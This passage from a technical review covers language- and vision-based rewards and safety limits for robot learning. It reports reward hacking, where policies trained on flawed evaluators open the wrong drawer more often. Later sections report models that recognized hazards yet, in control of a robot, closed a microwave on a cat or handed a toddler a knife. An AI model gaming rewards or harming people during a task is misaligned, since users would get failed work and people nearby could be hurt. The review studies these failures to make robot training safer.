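Robometer's scores seem to have reflected the kind of task but not which drawer the instruction named. When the researchers changed the instruction to "open the top drawer", attempts that had opened the middle drawer still scored higher on average (0.75) than attempts that had opened the top one (0.60). When they changed it to "pick up the cup", every group's average fell below 0.02.

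The researchers also ran the policies on a physical arm without further training, with 120 attempts for each condition. Wrong-object failures rose from 8.3% with the initial policy to 24.2% after training on Robometer, compared with 10.0% after training on the simulator's measurement. Success rose from 10.8% to 17.5% with Robometer and to 20.0% with the simulator's measurement. The 95% interval for the difference in wrong-object failures runs from about 4 to 25 percentage points, so training on Robometer fairly clearly led to more of these failures, but how many more is uncertain.

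### Why both outcomes become more common

Training methods often penalize a policy for moving too far from its initial behaviour. Suppose outcome $i$ has reward $r_i$, frequency $q_i$ before training and frequency $p_i$ afterwards. Training then maximizes

$$\sum_i p_i r_i-\beta\sum_i p_i\ln\frac{p_i}{q_i},$$

where the second sum, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, measures how much the frequencies have changed. A larger $\beta$ makes change more expensive.

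At the maximum, moving a little probability from one outcome to another can't improve the total. This means that $r_i-\beta\ln(p_i/q_i)$ must have the same value for every outcome. Solving for $p_i$ gives

$$p_i=\frac{q_i\,e^{r_i/\beta}}{\sum_j q_j\,e^{r_j/\beta}},$$

so the new frequency is proportional to the old frequency times $e^{r_i/\beta}$. The next table works through an illustrative case with $\beta=0.5$.

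| Outcome | Before | Reward | Before × $e^{r/\beta}$ | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 17% | 0.80 | 0.842 | 34% |
| Wrong drawer | 14% | 0.75 | 0.627 | 25% |
| Other failure | 69% | 0.20 | 1.029 | 41% |

Opening the wrong drawer becomes much more common even though it earns less than success. It mostly replaces other failures, which earn far less. When optimization is weak (large $\beta$), an outcome becomes more common if its reward is above the average across all attempts, which is 0.38 here.

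Under strong optimization ($\beta=0.01$) with the same rewards, success rises above 99%, because even a lead of 0.05 is then enough to decide the outcome. If the rewards for success and the wrong drawer were swapped, wrong-drawer outcomes would rise above 99% instead. Something similar happened in a simpler experiment in which training only chose among 24 fixed noise patterns for the policy. In one run, wrong-object failures rose from 8 to 54 out of 64 attempts, and successes fell from 12 to 4.

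Real reward models give different scores to attempts with the same outcome, so the researchers averaged $e^{r/\beta}$ over the attempts in each group. They chose $\beta$ to match the increase in reward that training had produced. For Robometer, the formula predicted that success would rise by 9.7 points and wrong-object failures by 7.2. Over all eight training runs, the measured increases were 10.0 and 10.2. The formula only accounts for changes in how often existing behaviours occur. Training can also create new behaviours, which may explain part of the difference.

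### Checking before training, and a repair

A designer can use this explanation before training because it requires only the initial policy's attempts. The designer labels each attempt's outcome and scores the attempt with the proposed reward. If wrong-object failures have a higher average score than the attempts they could replace, training will probably make them more common. In the drawer task, Robometer gave wrong-object failures an average score of 0.61, compared with 0.32 for all attempts.

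Choosing the right comparison group requires some knowledge of the policy. In another task, a robot had to place a bright red cube on a block while a decoy cube stood nearby. The initial policy mostly chose a cube by its position, so it sometimes stacked the decoy instead of the target, and those were the two outcomes to compare. Robometer scored stacks higher when the cube came from one of the positions. When a similar-looking decoy stood there, training raised wrong-object stacks from 20% to 69%. In two other arrangements, where the check predicted no problem, wrong-object stacks fell from 18% to zero.

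The check's prediction was right in all nine studies, and the researchers made seven of those predictions before training. The check needed 120 to 512 labelled attempts, roughly a tenth or less of the 5,040 in a training run. This is good evidence for the check, although it comes from two tasks and one kind of failure that the researchers already knew to look for.

Their repair changes the images that the reward model scores. After a simulated attempt, software returns every object that the instruction doesn't mention to its starting position and renders the images again. If the robot opened only the upper drawer, the new images show that drawer back where it started. The average score for wrong-object failures fell from 0.61 to 0.19, below the new overall average of 0.27.

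Training on these scores raised success by 14.1 points and wrong-object failures by only 1.9, about the same as training on the simulator's measurement. On the physical arm, the resulting policies opened the wrong drawer in 10.8% of attempts. Re-rendering the images without moving anything back did not help.

Successes fell from 88 to 25 out of 512 when the researchers tried a simpler rule, which cancelled the reward if any unmentioned object moved by more than a millimetre. Most good attempts had nudged another drawer slightly, so they lost the reward too.

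Re-rendering needs a simulator during training, and it only removes credit for moving unmentioned objects. It would not help with a cup behind the cabinet, because the instruction mentions the cup. The software would leave the cup there, and the new image would still show a closed drawer.

### Tuning the instruction on demonstrations

Designers can also reduce false positives by changing the instruction, as Gumbsch and colleagues do with their method, Demo2Reward. It addresses the problem they saw in nut assembly, where false positives let the predicted reward rise without any success.

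The method starts with a few demonstrations, usually three in simulation and ten on the physical robot. Software cuts each one off at every possible point, producing many clips, most of them unfinished. A second vision-language model suggests a new wording for the instruction after looking at a demonstration, the current instruction and some of the reward model's mistakes. The software repeats this 100 times, keeping any improvement. It makes ten separate runs because a run can get stuck on an instruction that makes the reward model reject everything.

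On a can-moving task, tuning the instructions cut false positives from 26.1% to zero. True positives also fell, from 100% to 68.8%, but this is probably a good trade because missed successes harm learning much less than false positives do. In simulation, policies trained with the tuned instructions succeeded up to 40% more often. On a physical arm putting a lid on a pot, tuning gave about the same success rate as a manually defined success check.

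The zero is less reassuring than it sounds because it comes from the same demonstrations that the method used for tuning. All the negative examples are unfinished parts of successful attempts. None involves a wrong drawer or a cup behind a cabinet, so they provide almost no evidence about such failures. The researchers add that the instruction could overfit to the demonstrations if the visual conditions change.

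Tuning can also change what the instruction means. Some new wordings included an instruction to ignore slight misalignment, and a wording could describe a blue stick as red because that better matched how the model perceived the image. In the drawer task, "ignore minor gaps" might improve the scores while removing part of what the speaker asked for. A person should therefore compare the final wording with the original request.

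### An order for the tests

For the cup and the drawer, a designer could run the tests in this order. The early tests need only recordings or staged scenes, so they can rule out a bad reward before training begins.

1. **Paraphrases.** Score the same recordings with several wordings of the instruction, and look for the kind of changes that RoboRMBench found. Then change the meaning, for example by asking for a bowl instead of a cup, and check that the scores fall.
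2. **Near misses.** Stage attempts that break just one requirement. Leave the cup beside the drawer, leave the drawer two centimetres open, close the drawer before moving the cup, or push with 25 newtons. *The Dark Side of Rich Rewards* (2024) found that visual reward models gave high rewards even when researchers had altered the attempt or the instruction so that they no longer matched. If a 25-newton push doesn't lower the score, the evaluator needs a force sensor.
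3. **Occluded views.** Record pairs of attempts that end with the same image, one with the cup in the drawer and the other with it behind the cabinet. If the evaluator gives both the same score, check whether earlier frames or another camera could tell them apart. If not, the designer needs another sensor or an inspection.
4. **The initial policy's own failures.** Run the policy that training will start from and open the drawer after each attempt. Sort the failures by type and compare each type's average score with that of the attempts it could replace. A high-scoring type is a warning even if successes score higher still. Stage extra examples of rare failures, because a type that appears once in 200 attempts can become common during training.
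5. **An independent sensor during training.** Put a scale in the drawer and a force sensor on the wrist, and keep at least one way of checking each requirement out of the reward. Test the policy at regular intervals and record success, every type of failure and the highest force. Pause training if any type of failure becomes more common as the reward rises.

The last test needs enough attempts to detect a change. In an earlier hardware trial for *CriticHack*, wrong-object failures rose from 22.5% to 37.5%, but 40 attempts per policy were too few to rule out chance. If a designer also uses the sensor to choose the best version of a policy, that version's score will tend to be too high, so its final success rate should come from new attempts.

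## What has worked on physical robots?

A language-specified reward can shape a physical robot's behaviour in two main ways. A team can train the policy in a simulator, where a program reads the state, and then copy the finished policy to the robot. Or the team can train on the robot itself, with an evaluator scoring each real attempt, usually from video.

The first approach, training in simulation, needs the reward only in the simulator, but the policy must also work on the physical robot. Differences between the simulator and the physical world, called the *sim-to-real gap*, make a trained policy behave differently there. Training on the robot avoids this gap, but attempts are slow and the evaluator has only the robot's own sensors.

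### DrEureka: from a simulator to a robot dog

A common way to address the gap between simulation and reality is domain randomization, which varies physical parameters such as friction and mass during training. The policy then has to work under many simulated conditions, some of which may resemble the real ones. Narrow ranges can exclude the real conditions, while very wide ranges can include conditions under which no policy can succeed.

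Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *DrEureka*, had GPT-4 choose these ranges as well as write the reward:

1. GPT-4 writes reward programs as in Eureka, but the prompt also asks it to consider terms for stability and smooth movement. The search keeps the best program and its policy, $\pi_0$.
2. Software runs $\pi_0$ in altered simulations, changing one physical parameter at a time, and records which values the policy can tolerate.
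3. GPT-4 receives the tolerated range for each parameter, chooses which ones to vary and sets narrower ranges. It does this 16 times.
4. A learning algorithm trains new policies for each of the 16 sets of ranges, using the same reward program.

For a parameter $p$, the limits of the tolerated range are

$$\ell_p=\min\{v:\pi_0\text{ succeeds with }p=v\},\qquad h_p=\max\{v:\pi_0\text{ succeeds with }p=v\}.$$

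Since the other parameters stay at their defaults, this test can miss bad combinations. A policy might cope with a slippery floor or weak motors alone, yet fall over when it faces both.

A simulated robot can often score higher by overworking its motors. The safety instruction in the first step makes GPT-4 more likely to propose penalties for this, but the score used to select the winning program still does not include those penalties, as in Eureka.

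The researchers tested the policies on a Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot that had to walk along a 5-metre track at 2 metres per second.

| Reward and randomization used in training | Speed (m/s) | Distance (m) |
|---|---|---|
| Eureka's reward, no randomization | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, no randomization | 1.21 | 4.17 |
| DrEureka's reward, full tolerated ranges | 1.43 | 4.33 |
| DrEureka's reward, GPT-4's ranges, average of 16 sets | 1.66 | 4.64 |
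| DrEureka's reward, GPT-4's ranges, best set | 1.83 | 5.00 |
| DrEureka's reward, ranges GPT-4 chose without step 2 | 0.09 | 0.31 |
| Human-designed reward and ranges | 1.32 | 4.17 |

The first two rows differ only in the reward, but the robot walks in only one of them. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026), a review, also notes this contrast. Without step 2, policies from 15 of the 16 sets of ranges moved jerkily and dangerously, and many immediately triggered the cut-off that protects the motors.

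The average of 1.66 is a fairer summary than the best result, because the researchers could not identify the best set in simulation and had to test all 16 on the robot to find it. The comparison with the human design is also slightly uneven, because its policy had learned to walk at a range of speeds.

In a second task, a robot hand rotated a cube for up to 20 seconds. The policy received joint angles but not the cube's position. DrEureka's best policy turned the cube by 9.39 radians, about one and a half turns, compared with 3.24 for the human-designed policy. DrEureka's policies averaged 4.67 radians but dropped the cube after an average of 16.3 seconds, while the human-designed policy held it for the full 20.

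The best-known demonstration had the robot dog walk on a yoga ball. The simulator couldn't model a soft, bouncy ball accurately, but the robot still stayed on a real one for an average of 15.4 seconds in the laboratory. A loose strap tied to a person limited its movement and would have caught it in a fall. Outdoors, with its speed limited, the robot kept going for more than four minutes. This was impressive in 2024, though balancing may not require very accurate simulated physics, because the robot can keep correcting its errors.

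### What followed in simulation

ARCHIE, by Turcato, Iovino and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Autonomous Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Robotic Manipulation with Large Language Models*, aims to get a usable reward on the first attempt. A person describes the task, including what counts as success and failure. GPT-4 turns this into code for intermediate rewards and a check for success, and the system adds a final reward of

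$$R_F=10\,T\max\Big(\sum_{k\in K_+}r^k,\;1\Big),$$

where $T$ is the maximum number of steps and the sum covers the positive intermediate rewards at that moment. As long as these rewards are highest at the finish, the final reward is at least ten times everything the robot has collected along the way. Finishing therefore pays much better than lingering in a state that earns partial credit.

This formula would enforce the 20-newton limit poorly if the program treated excess force as a penalty. With ARCHIE's $T$ of 1,000, success adds at least 10,000 to the reward, whereas pushing 10 newtons too hard for five steps subtracted only 5 in the earlier reward program, even with the larger weight. The designer would instead need to make excess force a failure condition that ends the attempt, which ARCHIE allows.

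Policies trained on ARCHIE's rewards reached high success rates on most of ten simulated tasks with a two-armed ABB YuMi robot. Policies trained on rewards based only on distance solved just a few of the tasks.

There is much less evidence from the real YuMi. Turcato and colleagues show it performing some of the tasks on video but give no success rates. The robot used a position controller to follow trajectories that the policy had produced in simulation. The videos therefore show that the real arm can make the movements, but they are weak evidence that the policy could respond if an object slipped.

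DrEureka did not use camera images, but later work has tried to incorporate them. In *DexSim2Real* (2026), a vision-language model rates how realistic the simulator's images look, and an optimizer uses those ratings to adjust the randomization.

### Scoring real attempts

The most direct evidence for visual rewards comes from training on robots. Lee and colleagues used RoboReward 8B to improve a WidowX arm's existing policy on two tasks. They compared its rewards with those from Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 and from a person. Both models scored each attempt from 1 to 5 when it ended, while the person gave 1 for a success and 0 otherwise.

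Each training run lasted 6,000 steps and included at least 86 attempts of at most 70 steps each. The table gives success rates over 20 test trials.

| Reward | Put toy monkey on towel | Open drawer |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | 5% | 10% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |
| RoboReward 8B | 50% | 80% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |

The improvement over the starting policy is too large to be due to chance in the test trials. The gap between RoboReward and the person is less certain, because 10 successes in 20 trials on the monkey task are consistent with a true success rate of about 27% to 73%, at 95% confidence.

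The learning algorithm, DSRL, needed so few attempts because it built on an existing policy. That policy turns random noise into movements, and DSRL learns which noise to feed it. This mostly selects among things the robot can already do, so the method depends on a starting policy that sometimes succeeds.

Liang and colleagues used the same algorithm to test Robometer on a Franka arm controlled by $\pi_0$, a general-purpose robot policy. In the first task, the arm had to take a bowl out of a tall dish rack and put it on the table. In the second, it had to put a toy ear of corn in a pot and then put the lid on. Robometer determined when each stage was complete.

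After 10,000 steps, success over 20 trials rose from 20% to 85% on the bowl task and from 20% to 70% on the corn task. The bowl task's steps took about 45 minutes or less. With RoboReward 4B, the smaller RoboReward model, success was 55% on the bowl task and 20% on the corn task.

The bowl task's reward also discouraged stalling. The reward for each step before success was Robometer's progress estimate minus 1, so hovering at 90% complete earned −0.1 per step. RoboReward gave the maximum score to 45 failed attempts, often because the arm had moved the wrong object, and this ended those attempts early with a high reward. All 18 attempts that Robometer classified as successful in its run were real successes, but that is too few to rule out such mistakes elsewhere.

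A harder test is to start from random movements. In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) trained a model that writes out its reasoning about each new frame before estimating progress. Using only its rewards, robots reached at least 50% success on 24 of 40 tasks, but only six of the 40 used a physical arm. Rewards from Robometer and RoboReward led to almost no success in the same tests, except on a few tasks in one simulator. These two models' success on real arms therefore seems to depend heavily on a good starting policy.

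### Reinforcement learning in simulation, imitation on the robot

*Large Reward Models* (Wu, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) includes both reinforcement learning and real robots but never combines them, so its hardware evidence is easy to overestimate. The reinforcement learning took place in a simulator, where training on the model's progress scores raised success from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 60.7% for training on the simulator's own reward.

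On the physical robots, the researchers recorded 60 attempts per task and used the model to score them afterwards. They copied the best attempts several times in the training data, cut off middling ones shortly after their best moment, and discarded the rest. The robots then learned by imitating what remained. The table gives success rates over 60 trials.

| Task | Starting policy | Scored by untrained Qwen3-VL | Scored by Large Reward Model |
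|---|---|---|---|
| Put toy giraffe in bowl | 38.3% | 45.0% | 56.7% |
| Stack can on cube | 43.3% | 31.7% | 55.0% |
| Open drawer | 46.7% | 18.3% | 61.7% |
| Pull tissue from box | 8.3% | 95.0% | 88.3% |

The drawer row shows that filtering attempts with an unsuitable evaluator can make a real robot much worse at a task it has already half learned.

Claims that one reward model is better than another also need some caution. Liang and colleagues found Robometer better than RoboReward, Schroeder and colleagues found SOLE-R1 better than both, and Wu and colleagues found the same of their own model. In each case, the winning model's developers ran the comparison. Some of them also used RoboReward to score attempts in progress, although its developers had trained it to judge how an attempt ended.

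The next table separates what these groups tested on hardware from what they tested only in simulation.

| Work | Evidence from physical robots | Evidence from simulation only |
|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues, DrEureka | Walking, cube rotation and yoga-ball results | The search for a reward program and tolerated ranges |
| Turcato and colleagues, ARCHIE | Videos of some tasks, without success rates | Every success rate |
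| Lee and colleagues, RoboReward | Two tasks, 20 trials per reward | The link between a reward model's accuracy and the trained policy's success |
| Liang and colleagues, Robometer | Two tasks, 20 trials each | Learning from scratch faster than with a success-only reward |
| Schroeder and colleagues, SOLE-R1 | Six tasks, one training run each, typically 10 test episodes | The other 34 tasks |
| Wu and colleagues, Large Reward Models | Imitation of scored attempts, four tasks, 60 trials each | All reinforcement learning |

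### What the physical world adds

Simulators often model contact inaccurately. A simulator may represent a drawer's resistance as a single friction coefficient, while a real drawer can stick at one point and slide freely at the next. Training a policy for every possibility can make it too forceful. When Ma and colleagues used the full tolerated ranges of physical parameters, including a very wide one for friction, the robot dog learned to push harder than it needed to. A drawer-closing policy that did the same could easily exceed 20 newtons.

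A policy that explores at random will also run into the limits of the robot's motors. Schroeder and colleagues kept their arm inside a small box-shaped region, raised slightly above the table so that the gripper would not scrape it, and fixed the gripper's angle. These precautions protect the equipment, but they also make the task easier to learn. They also defined success leniently, counting a drawer as closed if it came within about a centimetre of shut at any point in the attempt.

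Wu and colleagues' model took about 0.36 seconds to score progress and 7 seconds to compare two images, so in simulation they reused each score for ten steps. SOLE-R1 took about 1 second to score each frame, while GPT-5 took 9 and Gemini 3 Pro took 8. Experiments with GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro lasted up to five hours, compared with two for SOLE-R1.

A late score is mostly an inconvenience for learning, because the software can attach it to the recording afterwards, but it comes too late to enforce a force limit. The controller on Schroeder and colleagues' arms updated their movements 100 times a second, so a hard push would be over before a one-second evaluation could finish. The arms had force sensors at the wrist, but the experiments did not use them.

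Someone also has to reset the scene after each attempt. Schroeder and colleagues' system carried out about 1,500 actions an hour in attempts of 20 steps, or roughly 75 resets an hour. Liang and colleagues describe their training as automatic, but a person still reset the scene.

To reset the cup task, a person would have to open the drawer and take the cup out, and could record whether it was there with one button press. A team that already resets by hand therefore has little reason to rely on a visual model's guess about what is in the drawer. The visual model becomes more useful if a machine does the resets, but then the cup being hidden in the drawer is a problem again.

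These constraints limit the amount of training. Wu and colleagues' simulated run used about 768,000 steps. At 1,500 actions an hour, a physical arm would need 512 hours, or about three weeks nonstop. The gripper pads, motors and drawer would wear during that time, and the drawer might need a different push by the end.

### Should the training stay in simulation?

*The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, by Vedder, argues that robots should do most of their reinforcement learning in simulation. Vedder expects robotics to follow language models, which first imitated huge amounts of human text and then improved through reinforcement learning in software environments. Robots trained by imitation are still unreliable, and Vedder considers it untenable for people to correct them by hand on every new task. Vedder proposes copying real scenes into a conventional physics simulator,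 training the policy there, and returning it to the robot.

A simulator can run hundreds of thousands of steps without wearing out hardware, reset itself, and supply the variables that reward code needs. ARCHIE already recreates real scenes in simulation to a modest extent, by detecting the objects in a camera image, working out their positions and placing matching 3D models in the simulator.

Robots encounter conditions that their simulators leave out. Randomization varies only the parameters its designers chose, and a scan of a kitchen captures the shape of a drawer but not how it sticks. An inaccurate simulator doesn't always prevent transfer, since the yoga ball policy transferred even though the simulated ball was wrong. But a force limit leaves less room for error than balancing does. If the simulated drawer closes with 12 newtons and the real one needs 25, a policy that has learned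 to close the drawer fully may exceed the limit on its first attempt.

Vedder's preference for conventional simulators is also open to question. The alternative is a world model, a network that learns from data to predict what happens next. In *Achieve What You Imagined* (2026), reinforcement learning with feedback from a world model raised average success on four real-robot tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. In a small trial by Liang and colleagues, a world model generated possible attempts, Robometer ranked them, and success on a real arm rose from 20% to 70%.

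None of these groups put equal effort into training the same task in simulation and on a real robot, so the evidence doesn't show which works better. For the cup and the drawer, simulation seems better for most of the training, with the drawer's friction varied widely and any attempt ended if it exceeds the force limit. The team would then need a shorter period on the real robot, with a working force sensor and a person opening the drawer, to find conditions the simulator missed.

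## Can safety limits be stated in words and learned?

As in the sticky-drawer example, a penalty in the reward may be too small to stop an agent from breaking a safety limit, and rare violations need an especially large penalty. Suppose a fast route earns 10 and breaks the limit 20% of the time, while a safe route earns 6 and never breaks it. With a penalty of $p$ per violation, the fast route earns $10-0.2p$ on average, which is more than 6 whenever $p$ is below 20. Training then favours the fast route, even though it sometimes breaks the limit.

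A penalty of 25 would work here, but if the fast route broke the limit only 5% of the time, the penalty would have to exceed 80. Designers rarely know these numbers before training. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2021) warn in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* that choosing a huge penalty to be safe can destabilize training and produce an agent that doesn't move. DrEureka's safety instructions don't avoid this problem, because they only add terms to the reward.

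### Setting a budget

A *constrained Markov decision process* keeps the limit separate from the reward. Each step has a cost $c_t$ as well as a reward $r_t$, and the designer sets a budget $d$ for the total cost:

$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t r_t\Big]\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)=\mathbb E\Big[\sum_t\gamma^t c_t\Big]\le d.$$

If an attempt that breaks the limit is assigned a cost of 1 and there is no discounting, $J_C$ is the share of attempts that break it. The designer can then ask for "at most 5%" without working out what penalty would achieve that.

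Many algorithms find the penalty automatically with a *Lagrange multiplier*, $\lambda$. The policy maximizes reward minus $\lambda$ times cost, and after each batch of attempts the algorithm updates

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\;\lambda+\eta(\hat J_C-d)\big),$$

where $\hat J_C$ is the average cost in the batch and $\eta$ is a step size. The penalty rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

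In the route example, let $d=0.05$ and $\eta=10$, and start with $\lambda=0$. Each batch on the fast route adds 1.5 to $\lambda$. After 14 batches $\lambda$ is 21, and the safe route becomes the better choice. Each batch on the safe route then subtracts 0.5, so $\lambda$ hovers around 20. The policy takes the fast route about a quarter of the time and breaks the limit in about 5% of attempts, as the budget allows.

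### HazardWorld: limits in people's own words

The cost function still has to come from somewhere, and designers usually write it as a formula or a program. Yang and colleagues created HazardWorld to test whether an agent could work from a sentence instead. They gave online workers a picture of a simulated world and an exact limit, and asked them to put the limit into words. The sentences cover three types of constraint:

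- A *budgetary* constraint restricts how often something may happen, such as walking on lava at most five times.
- A *relational* constraint sets a minimum distance, as in "Water will hurt you if you are two steps or less from them."
- A *sequential* constraint depends on earlier events, as in "Make sure you don't walk on water after walking on grass."

The grid version builds on BabyAI and has 984 sentences. The agent collects objects on a 13-by-13 board but sees only a 7-by-7 area around itself. The robot version has 2,381 sentences and uses Safety Gym, a simulator in which a simple robot drives to a goal among obstacles. The robot observes 109 numbers, including its speed and its distance from nearby objects.

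The researchers' agent has two parts, a *constraint interpreter* and a policy network. In the grid version, the interpreter reads the sentence and the agent's view, marks which visible squares are forbidden, and estimates how many violations the sentence allows. For sequential constraints, it also keeps a memory of the squares the agent has visited. The policy network uses this information to choose the action. The researchers trained the interpreter first, on random exploration, so that the policy would not learn from a half-trained interpreter's mistakes.

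They tested the agent on new maps with sentences it had never seen. They also changed the reward, so that a key worth 3 points in training was now worth −3. The agent earned up to 11 times as much reward as several baselines and committed up to 1.8 times fewer violations. Because the limit is separate from the reward, the agent could keep what it had learned about lava while learning a new task. It could also follow several constraints at once by adding up their forbidden squares, although it had trained on one at a time.

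The results are good evidence that an agent can learn to interpret varied wording. They don't show whether people can express limits they care about, because the researchers supplied every limit. The simulator also supplied the correct forbidden squares and budgets for training the interpreter. Since the method restricts only the average number of violations, an agent that crosses lava ten times in half its attempts and never in the rest still stays within a budget of five.

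### Limits on a whole attempt

Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, remove the need to label forbidden squares. Their method learns to judge whether an entire attempt violates a constraint written in words, so it can handle limits that depend on a running total. Under one such constraint, the agent starts with 20 health points, loses 3 for each step on lava and 2 for each step on grass, and must not die.

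To collect training data, an agent moves at random and a program uses templates to describe which constraints each attempt has broken. As in CLIP, one network turns the attempt into a list of numbers and another does the same for the description. Training makes the two lists similar when the attempt breaks the described constraint and dissimilar when it does not. Another term in the training objective makes the similarity peak at the step where the violation happens.

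This score can detect a violation, but by then it is too late to steer the agent away. The method therefore also gives a cost to each earlier step:

$$\hat c_t=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } \operatorname{sim}(\tau_t,y)\ge\beta,\\ g(\tau_t,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $\tau_t$ is the attempt up to step $t$, $y$ is the sentence, and $\beta$ is the threshold for a violation. The network $g$ outputs a number between 0 and 1 that depends partly on how closely the attempt so far matches the sentence. Training makes the costs before the violation sum to a predicted total for that sentence. In the health-points example, lava had a higher cost than grass, and both costs rose as the agent ran low on points.

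Dong and colleagues tested over 200 constraints in HazardWorld's grid and a simulated robot navigation task. Agents trained on the predicted costs earned similar rewards to agents trained on the correct ones but broke the limits less often, in the best case about a quarter as often. The correct cost stayed at zero until a violation ended the episode, so it didn't show which earlier steps had been risky. Without the step-by-step costs, the method did about as well as the correct cost, so its advantage probably comes from earlier feedback rather than better judgement about violations.

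The model caught 98% of violations, and 81% of its alarms were correct. Training may make the violations it missed more common, as with errors in a reward. The researchers acknowledge that the trained agents still broke some limits. The sentences came from templates, so they are a weaker test of everyday language than HazardWorld's.

### Learning a limit from good and bad examples

When nobody has stated a limit, people can still show what they do and don't want. Chua, Wang and Yao (2025), in *Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents*, propose learning constraints from demonstrations of both. They test this in a text navigation task on a 5-by-5 grid. The agent reads sentences such as "You are in room (2, 1)" and must reach the far corner without entering a danger zone.

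The system learns the probability that moving in a given direction from a given room breaks the limit. It learns this from attempts that avoided the danger zone and attempts that entered it. The table shows results from before the researchers added a second danger zone. The first three agents store their choices in a lookup table, and the others use DistilBERT, a small language model.

| Agent | Safe arrivals | Violations per attempt |
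|---|---|---|
| Table, no limit | 16% | 1.76 |
| Table, learned limit | 21% | 0.83 |
| Table, handwritten limit | 21% | 1.10 |
| DistilBERT, no limit | 30% | 1.34 |
| DistilBERT, learned limit | 20% | 0.00 |
| DistilBERT, handwritten limit | 90% | 0.08 |

DistilBERT with the learned limit never entered the danger zone, but it reached the goal only a fifth of the time. The handwritten limit produced a far more useful agent, since an agent can avoid the danger zone just by staying still. The differences among the first three rows are uncertain because results varied widely over the ten trials.

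Despite the title, the system in the first group learned a table of probabilities rather than a sentence that a person could read and correct. The experiment also subtracted the learned cost from the reward with a fixed weight of 0.5, so it had the same difficulty as any other fixed penalty.

### Describing danger to an image model

A designer could also describe the danger in words and have a vision-language model watch for it. Tetteh and Fleming (2026), in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL*, tried this with CLIP in simulated driving. The ordinary cost appears only when the car crashes, so they hoped a description such as "the racecar is about to crash into the barrier" would give an earlier warning. Matches with descriptions of danger could raise the Lagrange multiplier, and matches with descriptions of good driving added to the reward.

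Each episode had a cost budget of 25, and the researchers called a cost above 100 a catastrophe. The table gives the share of test episodes that ended in one.

| Traffic and map | Multiplier only | Multiplier and CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |

CLIP improved results on the hard setting but worsened them on the easy one. The improvement may have little to do with recognizing danger. In a separate racing simulation, CLIP's scores did not rise in the 40 steps before a collision, and the danger descriptions had almost no effect on the multiplier. On the hard setting, 28.6% of episodes with CLIP had no cost but almost no reward, compared with 5.2% without it, so some cars were probably driving less.

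The results also show that setting a budget doesn't ensure that the trained policy stays within it. If 31.6% of episodes have a cost above 100, the average cost must be above 31.6, which is over the budget of 25.

### Common-sense limits on robots

Many limits are difficult to write as a cost because there are so many. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) uses *semantic safety* to mean common-sense limits that nobody could list in full, such as keeping a soft toy off a hot stove. In its ASIMOV benchmark, models judge whether an instruction is undesirable in a particular scene. To make the scenes, a vision-language model suggested dangerous changes to ordinary photographs, such as adding a small child next to a robot, and an image generator made the changes. Other questions came from hospital injury reports.

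They also tested *constitutions*, lists of written rules that go into a model's prompt. With the best automatically generated constitution, the model's answers matched the benchmark's labels 84.3% of the time, more often than with human-written rules or no rules. A person can read and edit these rules without any retraining, but the robot's safety still depends on how well the model interprets them.

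*Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?* (Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues, 2025) presents ASIMOV-2.0, which is more relevant to the 20-newton rule because it adds limits specific to a robot. A prompt might state that the robot cannot lift more than 20 kilograms and ask the model to point to the objects the robot may handle. A response counts as a violation if any point lands on a prohibited object. The models available in September 2025 had violation rates between 38.6% and 75%.

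The same models did much better on text than on video. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 each identified the likely injury in over 90% of written scenarios. On videos, accuracy was 40 percentage points lower for GPT-5 and 27 points lower for Claude Opus 4.1.

Training helped with the robot-specific limits. Jindal and colleagues gave a robotics model 200 examples that checked each object against the limit, then used reinforcement learning with a penalty for pointing to a prohibited object. The resulting model had the lowest violation rate of those tested. This is direct evidence that a model can learn to apply limits written in words, though the model only marked points on a picture.

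Newer models appear to do better. Hansen and Xu (*Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*, 2026) report that Google DeepMind's model was better than its predecessor and other frontier models at following safety instructions and detecting nearby people. It also stopped a humanoid robot when someone came close. In November 2026 the company added a test of resistance to malicious prompts and reported a result of 99.5% for Gemini 4 Argon, according to EconoTimes (*Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance*, 2026). Google DeepMind developed both the models and the ASIMOV benchmarks, so tests by other groups are a useful check.

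### Recognizing a limit and keeping to it

Those other tests show that a model can recognize a hazard and still cause harm when it controls a robot. In *Look Before You Jump In*, Chang, Yang and colleagues (2026) built 91 simulated household scenes in which carrying out the instruction would cause harm. In one, the instruction is to close a microwave while a cat is in the door's path. When asked, GPT-6 Astra identified this as risky. When it controlled the robot arm, it planned to keep clear of the cat but closed the door and hit the cat.

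Ten of the twelve vision-language models judged more than 87% of the hazardous instructions to be risky, but when the models were in control, only two refused in more than 70% of episodes. In about half of the harmful episodes, the model's written comments never mentioned the hazard or the victim.

The researchers also tested *vision-language-action models* (VLAs), which turn camera images and an instruction directly into movements. These models almost never declined to act, and they caused little harm only because they usually failed at the task. Further training on harmless demonstrations made them better at safe tasks but more harmful in dangerous scenes. Constrained training is one possible remedy, and the survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes SafeVLA, which applies it to VLAs.

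Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026), in *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, found a similar gap in Claude models. The models nearly always behaved safely in written scenarios, but in simulations of the same situations, Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so this is not an estimate of how often it would happen in a home. They attribute many of the failures to models misunderstanding their surroundings, which better rules would not fix.

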